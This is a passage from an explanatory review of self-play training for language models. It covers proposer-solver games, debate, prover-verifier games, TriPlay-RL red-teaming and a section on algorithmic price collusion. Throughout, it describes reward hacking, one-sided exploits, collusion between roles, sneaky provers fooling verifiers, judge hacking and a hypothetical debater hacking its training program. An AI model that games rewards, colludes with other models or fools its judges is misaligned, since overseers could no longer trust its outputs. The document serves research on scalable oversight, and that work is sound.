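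Both strategies are one-sided exploits. At a solve rate of 26%, the solver's average reward is about −0.49, so the strategy doesn't benefit the solver.

Only the single best solve rate follows from the mathematics. The coin toss and tunnel vision are hypothetical strategies, and Wei and colleagues do not report that their proposer used either. They suggest that a proposer unaware of its own training might never find the coin toss, even if it were otherwise superintelligent. Tunnel vision seems more likely to arise by accident, because ordinary reward-seeking can narrow a model's output without that awareness.

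The appendix concludes that developers should not push this kind of self-play to its limit, even though they would in Go or chess. It recommends drawing tasks from large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping the proposer close to the strategy in its instructions. It also warns against using self-play to improve natural language without current human text, because two models can communicate well in ways people would not understand.

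### What happened when SSR trained

SSR's solver improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also did better than a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same repositories. But training lasted only 150 steps, which may be too few for a proposer to find an elaborate exploit.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for producing valid bugs and ignored the solve rate. The solver did almost as well as before. The incentive that the appendix analyses therefore had little effect over this length of training, probably because the proposer can learn very little from a single noisy number about how to adjust a bug.

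The proposer's instructions mattered more. When they only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Instructions to remove large pieces of code worked better, and a mixture of removals and reversals of past changes worked best. This somewhat supports the advice about real data, since much of the variety came from the project's own history.

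### Training with and without a data gate

Collapse is easier to produce when nothing checks the proposer's tasks. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles in a prediction game. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. When the data gate is on, it runs each program twice and admits the task to the training pool only if the program finishes and gives the same output both times. When the gate is off, any response that the training code can parse as a task enters the pool.

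The solver answers each task 16 times. A grounded reward pays 1 for an answer that matches the program's real output. A self-agreement reward instead pays each answer the share of the 16 that agree with it, without checking the truth. (Pu and colleagues call this a self-consistency reward.)

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. The solver succeeds by matching the real output if the proposer is grounded, or the output the proposer claimed if it is ungrounded. The coding column below gives accuracy on the prediction task, and the last column gives accuracy on a simpler version of that task.

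| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
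| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run that used the gate learned the coding task, while every run without it fell to a score below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. The runs without the gate also collapsed on two related tests, predicting a function's input and writing code. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more than the choice of reward. They ran every combination with the gate on except an ungrounded proposer with a grounded solver.

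All the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model, and the paper reports no repeats with different random seeds. The gap between 0.67 and 0.007 is much too large to be chance, but random variation could easily explain the gap between 0.71 and 0.67. The results therefore do not establish that grounded rewards are better than self-agreement once the gate is on.

### How agreement replaces accuracy

Suppose 10 of the solver's 16 answers give one output and the other 6 give another. Each answer in the larger group gets a reward of 0.625, and each in the smaller group gets 0.375. The average reward is about 0.53, so the update makes the majority answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. When all 16 answers agree, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and learning on that task stops.

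Pu and colleagues measured the difference between the solver's self-agreement reward and its true accuracy. In the two coding runs that combined self-agreement with an open gate, this difference rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver's answers matched one another almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. In the gated run with an ungrounded proposer, the difference stayed near zero. The likely reason is that when a program has one fixed output, correct attempts give the same answer, while mistaken attempts tend to differ from one another.

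### Which of these collapses is collusion?

The reward-sum test from the disguise game separates the cases. Let a be the solver's accuracy on a task and c its average self-agreement reward. If both roles have grounded rewards, the solver averages a, the proposer gets 1 − a, and the sum is always 1. If the solver has a self-agreement reward and the proposer a grounded one, the sum is

c + (1 − a) = 1 + (c − a)

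The term in brackets is the difference that Pu and colleagues measured. When it reaches 1, the sum reaches 2 and both roles receive full reward. The solver gives the same wrong answer every time, and the proposer receives its full reward because that answer is wrong.

This fits the definition of collusion, because the joint behaviour raises both rewards and defeats the purpose of the game. The solver is mainly responsible, since its reward would rise when its answers agreed with each other, whatever tasks it received. But the proposer has no incentive to change this, because tasks that led the solver back to correct answers would lower the proposer's reward.

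The collapse of the fully grounded run cannot be collusion, because the rewards sum to a constant. It is a one-sided exploit in which the proposer gains at the solver's expense. According to Pu and colleagues, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on factors such as random hashing, side effects or how decimal numbers are displayed. No solver can predict these reliably. Unlike SSR's reward, this proposer's reward has no penalty for impossible tasks, so an unpredictable program earns close to the maximum.

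### The twin task

To test whether Python itself caused the collapse, Pu and colleagues built a matching task in a small language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Without the gate, the solvers with self-agreement rewards still fell well below the untrained model's score of 0.53, while the solvers with grounded rewards scored 0.50 and 0.58.

This contrast is the best evidence that there are two separate mechanisms. Self-agreement can replace accuracy even when every valid task has a clear answer, while grounded training collapses only when tasks are ambiguous, and this language does not allow ambiguous tasks. The contrast also limits the paper's claim that no reward is enough to prevent collapse without the gate, because a grounded reward was enough here. Pu and colleagues reply that the language acts as a gate by ruling out ambiguous tasks.

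The twin task provides weaker evidence that gated training helps the solver learn. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The gated runs beat the untrained model by only 7 to 10 points, and the best run without the gate scored 0.58, which is hard to distinguish from the gated runs' scores.

### Why access to the truth can speed up collapse

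When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own attempts, the coding run with a grounded proposer collapsed sooner than the one with an ungrounded proposer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer that can check its tasks writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts agree more easily. But the paper also claims that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

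A grounded proposer earns the most reward when the solver's answer differs from the truth, so training pushes it towards tasks that the solver gets wrong. On those tasks, a solver rewarded only for agreement can settle on a false answer. An ungrounded proposer can earn the same reward by giving a wrong output as the correct one, without finding a task that misleads the solver.

Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the evidence for the effect comes from one pair of coding runs. In the twin task, the solver with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. With the gate on, a grounded proposer did no visible harm in either task.

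### When the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues also trained the ungrounded proposer and self-agreement solver with a gate that let through a fraction ε of the programs that failed its check.

| Leak rate ε | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Test accuracy was 0.674, and the difference between agreement and accuracy in training was 0.16 |
| 0.05 | The difference rose to 0.44, but test accuracy was still 0.668 |
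| 0.20 | Test accuracy was 0.651 |
| 0.40 | Test accuracy fell to 0.004, while a broader average over several tests stayed near its starting value |
| 0.70 | The broader average also fell slightly below its starting value |

Training had therefore started going wrong well before the tests showed it. A developer who watched only the broader average would also have missed the collapse at 0.40. Checking agreement against the truth on a sample of training tasks would have given the earliest warning.

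The thresholds would probably differ in another system, because ε is the share of failed programs that get through, and the share of admitted tasks that are invalid also depends on how often the proposer's programs fail. If half of them fail, a leak rate of 0.20 makes about 17% of the admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten fail, the same leak rate makes 64% invalid.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 0.05. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run whose gate stayed strict throughout. Pu and colleagues conclude that leaks harm even a stable model. But the run that leaked at 0.05 from the start ended at about 0.67. Late leaks may do more harm than early ones, or results at this leak rate may vary widely from run to run. It would take repeated runs to tell which.

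Even with a strict gate, the solver stopped improving late in training, after it had worked through the stored tasks. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool. Letting in invalid programs did not help. The researchers suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Self-agreement without collapse

Self-agreement rewards can work without a gate. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and algebra questions that it wrote itself. The solver earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority, and the proposer earned 1 if some but not all of the answers agreed.

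These rewards leave room for collusion. If 15 of 16 answers agree, the proposer gets full reward and the solver averages 0.94, even if the 15 are wrong. Yet accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. The averages over three runs varied by about one percentage point.

The model's starting ability may explain the difference. If a model multiplies correctly 79% of the time, its majority answer will usually be correct, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers. An arithmetic question also nearly always has one answer, which partly substitutes for a gate.

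Some of the gain came from learning to format answers correctly. A control that rewarded only correct formatting raised linear-equation accuracy to 55.3%, accounting for more than two thirds of the full improvement. For multiplication, the same control reached only 82.6%, so self-agreement contributed much more there. Pu and colleagues ran no such control, so formatting may also explain part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.67 in their gated runs.

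### Rewarding both roles for quality

A data gate suits tasks that a program can check. For open-ended instructions, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score the solver's replies and gave the proposer the negative of the average score. Some runs of this zero-sum game degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this helped. Only the solver gained from exploiting the reward model in this way, because a higher score for the solver means a lower reward for the proposer.

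The remedy was to have the original model score each exchange from 0 to 7 for quality and to add this score to both roles' rewards. The other reward terms cancel on average, so the two rewards now sum to twice the quality score, and the roles can gain together only through exchanges that score well for quality. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. This still leaves some room for collusion, since clear, undemanding questions with tidy answers would score well.

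The measured benefit was small. Each trained version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was compared with the original on AlpacaEval, where a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. Self-play starting from the original model won 40.6% of comparisons with the quality score and 40.1% without it. A model that had already had reinforcement learning on an existing dataset of requests won 40.9%, and further training with self-play raised this to 43.1% with the quality score but lowered it to 40.0% without it. These runs also used a more reliable reward model than the one that rewarded Python, and that may have prevented much of the trouble.

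### Checking that a question has an answer

A proposer that writes search questions can exploit the game by asking a question with a wrong or missing answer. To prevent this, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, give the proposer a known answer and have it search for facts from which to build a question. The solver first tries to answer from the documents the proposer found, without searching. The question enters the game only if the solver reaches the known answer. In the game, the solver has to find the documents itself.

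The proposer could still get around this check. For example, after finding five biographies, it could ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver could answer using those five documents, but nobody could answer by searching the whole web. Lu and colleagues made this harder by adding unrelated documents during the check.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Simple questions | Multi-step questions |
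|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The scores are average accuracy in percent. Without the check, training barely improved on the untrained model, so the check accounts for almost all of the gain on simple questions. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, because accuracy does not change smoothly as more are added.

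The check works like a data gate, or like the validity rules for GPT-Red's attacks, but the solver carries it out, so it also removes good questions that the current solver cannot answer even when given the evidence.

Training both roles also worked better than training either one alone. Full self-play averaged 49.5% across all seven benchmarks, compared with 44.2% when only the solver learned and 41.7% when only the proposer did. The solver that trained alone soon succeeded on about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on outside tests then began to fall.

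### Training the proposer first

Some failures involve no exploit. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) analyses a proposer that aims for a solve rate of 50% while the solver keeps improving. In this model, a solver of ability φ solves a question of difficulty τ with probability 1/(1 + e^(τ − φ)). If the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.5, the solve rate is about 38%, so the proposer's update makes the questions easier. But if the solver's ability rises to 1 before the update takes effect, the solve rate on the old questions is 62%, and the update should have made them harder.

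The theorem proves that this reversal happens whenever question difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities. It does not prove that training collapses, because the next update can correct the proposer.

Fan and colleagues also reproduced R-Zero, an earlier system that trains the proposer and the solver in turn. The fourth proposer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder than the fourth's. Neither role benefits from these changes in difficulty, so they reflect unstable optimisation rather than an exploit or collusion.

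DARC trains the proposer and solver one at a time, so that neither trains against a model that is still changing. It first trains the proposer against a fixed solver to write questions about given documents at three levels of difficulty. It then freezes the proposer and trains the solver on a fixed set of its questions. To supply the answers, a copy of the solver that can read the source document answers each question several times. DARC uses the majority answer and discards questions on which the votes are too divided.

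DARC raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base over nine benchmarks from 41.9% to 52.2%, compared with 48.2% for R-Zero. SPICE is a fairer comparison because it uses the same documents as DARC, though it trains both roles together. It reached 50.2%, so DARC's separate training and other changes combined account for a lead of two points. Replacing the trained proposer with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.4 on general reasoning, so most of the improvement did not depend on training a proposer.

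### Rewarding useful change in the solver

A more direct remedy is to reward the proposer for what its tasks teach the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates this by comparing the solver's gradient on a proposed task with its gradient on a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine between the two gradients, so it is highest when training on the task would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the reference problems. The proposer can earn this reward only for tasks that the solver solves in some but not all attempts.

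A random test or an endless chain of multiplications should score poorly under this reward, unless the reference problems require the same skill. But someone has to choose those problems, so the self-play now depends on outside guidance.

In its main test, *CompassPlay* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming tasks that the model wrote itself, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Over three runs, the model averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks, compared with 56.9% when the proposer's reward depended on difficulty. On mathematics, the averages were 50.4% and 47.7%, but the *CompassPlay* scores varied by nearly three points between runs. The *CompassPlay* runs also used about a third more computing. With equal computing, the leads fell to about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

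The gradient reward can also be exploited. In a second test, the proposer wrote theorems for the solver to prove, each based on a seed theorem that the solver had already proved. The reference was the proof of that seed, so the proposer could score well by returning the seed with new names. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. The exploit is one-sided because the proposer can copy the seed regardless of what the solver does.

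Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from its seed kept copies below 0.5% from iteration 60. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. Each method was run once, so a gap of 21 theorems is weak evidence. The version that copied its seeds had also stayed slightly ahead of the difficulty reward on average. The solver practised on every unsolved target in each iteration, so it kept improving even when most of the proposer's theorems were copies. The exploit would therefore not have been visible in the count of proved theorems.

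## Debate and prover-verifier training: contests decided by a judge

Proposer-solver training works best when a program can check the answers, but no program can check whether a policy would work or whether a long report is accurate. A capable model's answer may also contain flaws that a person would never find unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using self-play to expose those flaws. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, whose verdict determines their rewards.

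### The rules and the central claim

Debate is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see the question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person, or a model trained to predict people's verdicts, picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose two debaters disagree about where a traveller should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport, because each debater gains by raising what the other left out.

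In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very large questions. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent points to that half, the first debater splits it again, and after about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, a judge limited to a modest amount of computation can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

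The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true for a given judge, both debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play can find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They also describe how training could cycle instead. Once both debaters are honest, they no longer encounter lies and may lose the ability to refute them, which would let a debater that returns to lying win for a while.

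The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and without this rule the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. A search algorithm chose the moves, so the experiment did not test whether training leads to honest play. The players also could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas a debater using language can make up evidence.

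### What opposite rewards rule out

If both debaters tell the judge the same lie, one of them still has to lose. Either can improve its chances by exposing the lie, so an agreement to mislead the judge is unstable as long as the judge can recognise the lie once it is exposed. Irving and colleagues therefore reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so with that reward the debaters could collude by making false statements that are consistent with each other.

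Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, and the designer adds a bonus b to both rewards when the two debaters' statements agree. Evenly matched debaters that share a lie average 0.5 + b each. A debater that exposes the lie gets 1 but forfeits the bonus, so it gains 0.5 − b. In a single debate, sticking to the lie therefore earns more only if b is above 0.5.

Repeating the debate lowers this threshold. Suppose exposing the lie once ends the cooperation for good, and the debaters value each debate at 90% of the one before. The lost future bonuses are worth 9b, so a bonus of 0.05 is enough to sustain the lie. The debaters would need some memory of earlier debates to carry out the threat of ending cooperation. If their rewards are strictly opposite, they have no such bonus to protect, however often they meet.

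The debaters' rewards may also stop being opposite during training. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the training program so that both sides always win. The opponent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but it would have no reason to do so once the hack succeeded.

Giving debaters exactly opposite rewards does not help if the judge is easier to confuse than to inform. Suppose an informative debater beats a confusing one with probability w, and two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. Informing the judge is the better strategy against either kind of opponent if w is above 0.5, but if w is 0.4, confusing the judge is always better, so both debaters learn to do it and the verdict becomes worthless. This is not collusion, because neither debater earns more than it would in an honest debate. The problem does not show up in the rewards, because a model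 debating its own copy wins half the time whether both inform the judge or both confuse it.

The central claim is therefore that w is above 0.5 for the judge in use. Irving and colleagues give several reasons why it might not be. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and some arguments depend on concepts the judge does not understand or require the judge to weigh many weak pieces of evidence.

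### Debaters trained on short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested the idea with language models. Two copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters read a short story and debated a multiple-choice question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted, and it did not change while the debaters trained. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, but here one was assigned the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

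Each debater wrote two speeches and could read the opponent's first speech before writing its second. In training, the program sampled two versions of each speech and played out the rest of the debate from each. The reward was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, regardless of which answer was correct. A variant of DPO then raised the probability of the more convincing speech.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On a test of 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged the trained model debating a copy of itself than when it judged debates by the starting version. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. That answer is wrong half the time. After training, the consultant persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no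 more accurate.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, read separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point difference between a single consultant and a debate come from letting the judge read a case for each answer. Debates with one speech per side and no replies produced equally accurate verdicts. Refutation hardly affected the outcome, so the experiment provides little support for the claim about refuting lies.

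It provides better evidence that having an opponent discourages persuasion without evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained ones, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates under the training judge also correlated closely with those under an untrained GPT-4o (0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

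Adding an opponent does not eliminate judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a recent experiment that trained debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less hacking with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback, though it lists making judges harder to hack as future work. The skill gap between debater and judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap. Success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger.

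### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win by making its error impossible to locate. For example, the debate may be about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but cannot tell which, so it loses. This obfuscated arguments problem has also come up in practical experiments with debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person can check, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate.

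*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one. The prover wins or loses in proportion to the error in the estimate, and the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

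In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. A prover that also cannot find the factor has to bet blindly. If it bets that a claim is more than 90% likely to be true, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. This averages zero, so the prover no longer gains by hiding the flaw.

Honest provers now have a harder task, because an estimator can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 10 for a conclusion that needs ten claims to be true, and 4 for a majority verdict backed by two thirds of the studies.

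With d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while a suitable estimator can limit a prover that is always wrong to an average reward near zero. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, the guaranteed difference is 1/256, or about 0.004, although the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1. If rewards typically varied by about 1 between debates, it would take about 65,000 debates just to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference. The real difference could be larger than the guaranteed one, but training could easily miss the signal the theorem relies on. A revision dated July 2026 repairs the theorem by correcting the original version's definition of stability.

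### Two provers and a small verifier

Prover-verifier games do not use opposite rewards, and they train the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. Depending on its instructions, the large model plays either a helpful prover, which should convince the small verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky prover, which should convince it with wrong ones.

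The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the known answers. The prover's reward depends on how far its solution scores above the average for that problem. Any solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1.

| Role | Solution | Score 1.5 above average | Score 0.5 above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | Correct | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
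| **Helpful** | Wrong | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Sneaky** | Correct | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Sneaky** | Wrong | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The helpful prover and the verifier both do well when correct solutions get high scores. The designers want this shared interest, but it can also reward both models when the verifier doesn't check the mathematics. Suppose the helpful prover starts every solution with the same phrase, and most of its solutions are correct. The verifier could then score well by looking for the phrase and ignoring the arithmetic, and the helpful prover would get more reward by keeping the phrase.

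The sneaky prover makes this shortcut unreliable. It earns reward by adding the phrase to wrong solutions, and the next verifier trains on those solutions labeled as wrong. The phrase then no longer predicts which solutions are correct, so the verifier has to learn to use other features that do.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. They also tried rewarding the provers more for being correct or wrong, as their role required, than for convincing the verifier. The provers then stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier had learned to recognise each prover's style.

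The rounds also limit how much a prover and a verifier can adapt to each other. Each round first trains a new verifier from the original weights, then a new prover against it. Only the collected solutions carry over to the next round. The verifier trains on an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions from all the earlier provers, much as a player in fictitious play responds to the opponent's whole history.

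### How well the verifier and human checkers did

Kirchner and colleagues tested the finished verifiers by training new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful prover, the same kind of test that exposed the Go programs. When the verifier had about 1% of the prover's computing power, the new attackers could fool its first version but could not fool any later version within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with 0.1% of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fifth round. A longer attack might have succeeded, but the verifiers clearly became harder to fool, including by attackers trained on different rewards.

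Training became unstable when the verifier had only 0.01% of the prover's computing power. At the other extreme, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. For comparison, they had trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. The helpful prover solved more problems from round to round, and its solutions became easier to check. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's. The gap between the two provers in problems solved is known as the legibility tax.

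This comparison uses nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors. There is much weaker evidence that people also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the added difficulty.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. It reports stable training with no loss of accuracy.

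### TriPlay-RL and what anchors a judge that learns

Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because every problem had a known answer. Safety training has no such answers, but *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still trains the judge along with the players. An attacker, a defender and an evaluator start as copies of the same Qwen3 model and take turns learning. The evaluator labels each of the defender's replies as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender receives −1, 0 or +1 respectively. The attacker earns reward for eliciting unsafe replies from several defenders and for keeping the meaning of the original request, and loses reward for repeating earlier attacks.

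The evaluator learns from the attacks and replies that the game produces. Several outside models label each reply by majority vote, and the evaluator earns reward for matching that label, so it gains nothing by favouring the attacker or the defender.

Over ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender on JailBreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The evaluator's accuracy on 3,000 test replies rose from 97.0% to 98.2% at this size and from 54.9% to 64.3% at 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues do not explain the large gap in accuracy between the two sizes. They also did not run the same game with a frozen evaluator, so the results do not establish that training the evaluator made the defender safer.

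The ablations are more informative about the attacker. When it trained alone with no penalty for repetition, it succeeded in 98.2% of attacks on one weak model but less than 3% of attacks on a better-protected Llama model, and its prompts were almost identical. In the full game, its success rates were 85.4% and 6.6%, respectively, and its prompts were far more varied.

This design depends on the outside vote. If the evaluator learned from its own earlier verdicts instead, nothing would correct a shared mistake, and agreement could replace accuracy, as it did in the ungated runs of Pu and colleagues. Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 10% of replies, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 10% of the time when they are identical. Training also pushes the defender towards replies that score well, including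 unsafe ones that the whole panel labels as safe, so the error rate can rise even if the panel does not change. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may amplify errors.

The evaluator's test would probably not detect this. The test replies came from the original Qwen3-8B, not the trained defender, and Tan and colleagues kept only those on which two labelling methods agreed. That removes many of the ambiguous cases a defender could learn to exploit. A better check would have people label a fresh sample of the trained defender's replies after every round and compare their labels with both the evaluator's and the panel's. A growing gap between the people and the panel would mean that the panel had failed as an anchor.

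## Pricing agents that learn to collude, and language-model agents that coordinate

Unlike debaters with opposite rewards, two shops that sell similar goods can gain by cooperating. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Firms may keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to respond to a price cut, which economists call tacit collusion.

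Economists test whether learning programs do the same by having them set prices in simulated markets. The programs learn from playing each other, which is a form of co-training. Because the economists know the market's demand and costs, they can calculate what the firms would earn by competing or by setting prices jointly. This makes pricing the best-measured case of learned collusion.

### How punishment keeps prices high

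Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price in every period. The table gives one firm's profit for the period.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges the high price** | 10 | 2 |
| **Firm charges the low price** | 15 | 6 |

In a single period, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so in the only equilibrium both firms charge it and earn 6 each.

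Repetition allows a firm to punish a price cut. Suppose each firm charges the high price if both did so in the previous period, and otherwise charges the low price. This strategy is called a grim trigger, because one cut ends the high prices for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 in the next period. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts earns 15 once and 6 in every later period. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

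10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

where D is the profit from cutting, C the profit when both keep the high price, and P the profit during punishment. The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to charge the low price does best by charging it too.

A shorter punishment deters a price cut only if firms are more patient. If both firms return to the high price after two periods at the low one, the firm that cuts its price gains 5 and then loses 4δ + 4δ², so δ must be at least 0.72 to deter the cut. A one-period punishment costs the firm at most 4, so it never deters the cut.

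The firms also must not know when the game will end. If they do, both will cut their prices in the last period, because nobody can punish a cut afterwards. Since both will cut in the last period anyway, a cut in the second-to-last period can't be punished either, and the same reasoning leads them to cut in every earlier period.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would discover such strategies without instructions to collude. In their main market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. For every 100 potential customers, firm 1 sells

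q₁ = 100 e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. In the equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 1.92, where each earns 33.75. If one firm stays at 1.92, the other does best by cutting to about 1.66, which earns it about 41. The patience condition for a grim trigger is then δ ≥ 0.39, in line with the figure of about 0.4 that Calvano and colleagues give. They set δ to 0.95, so collusion was possible in principle.

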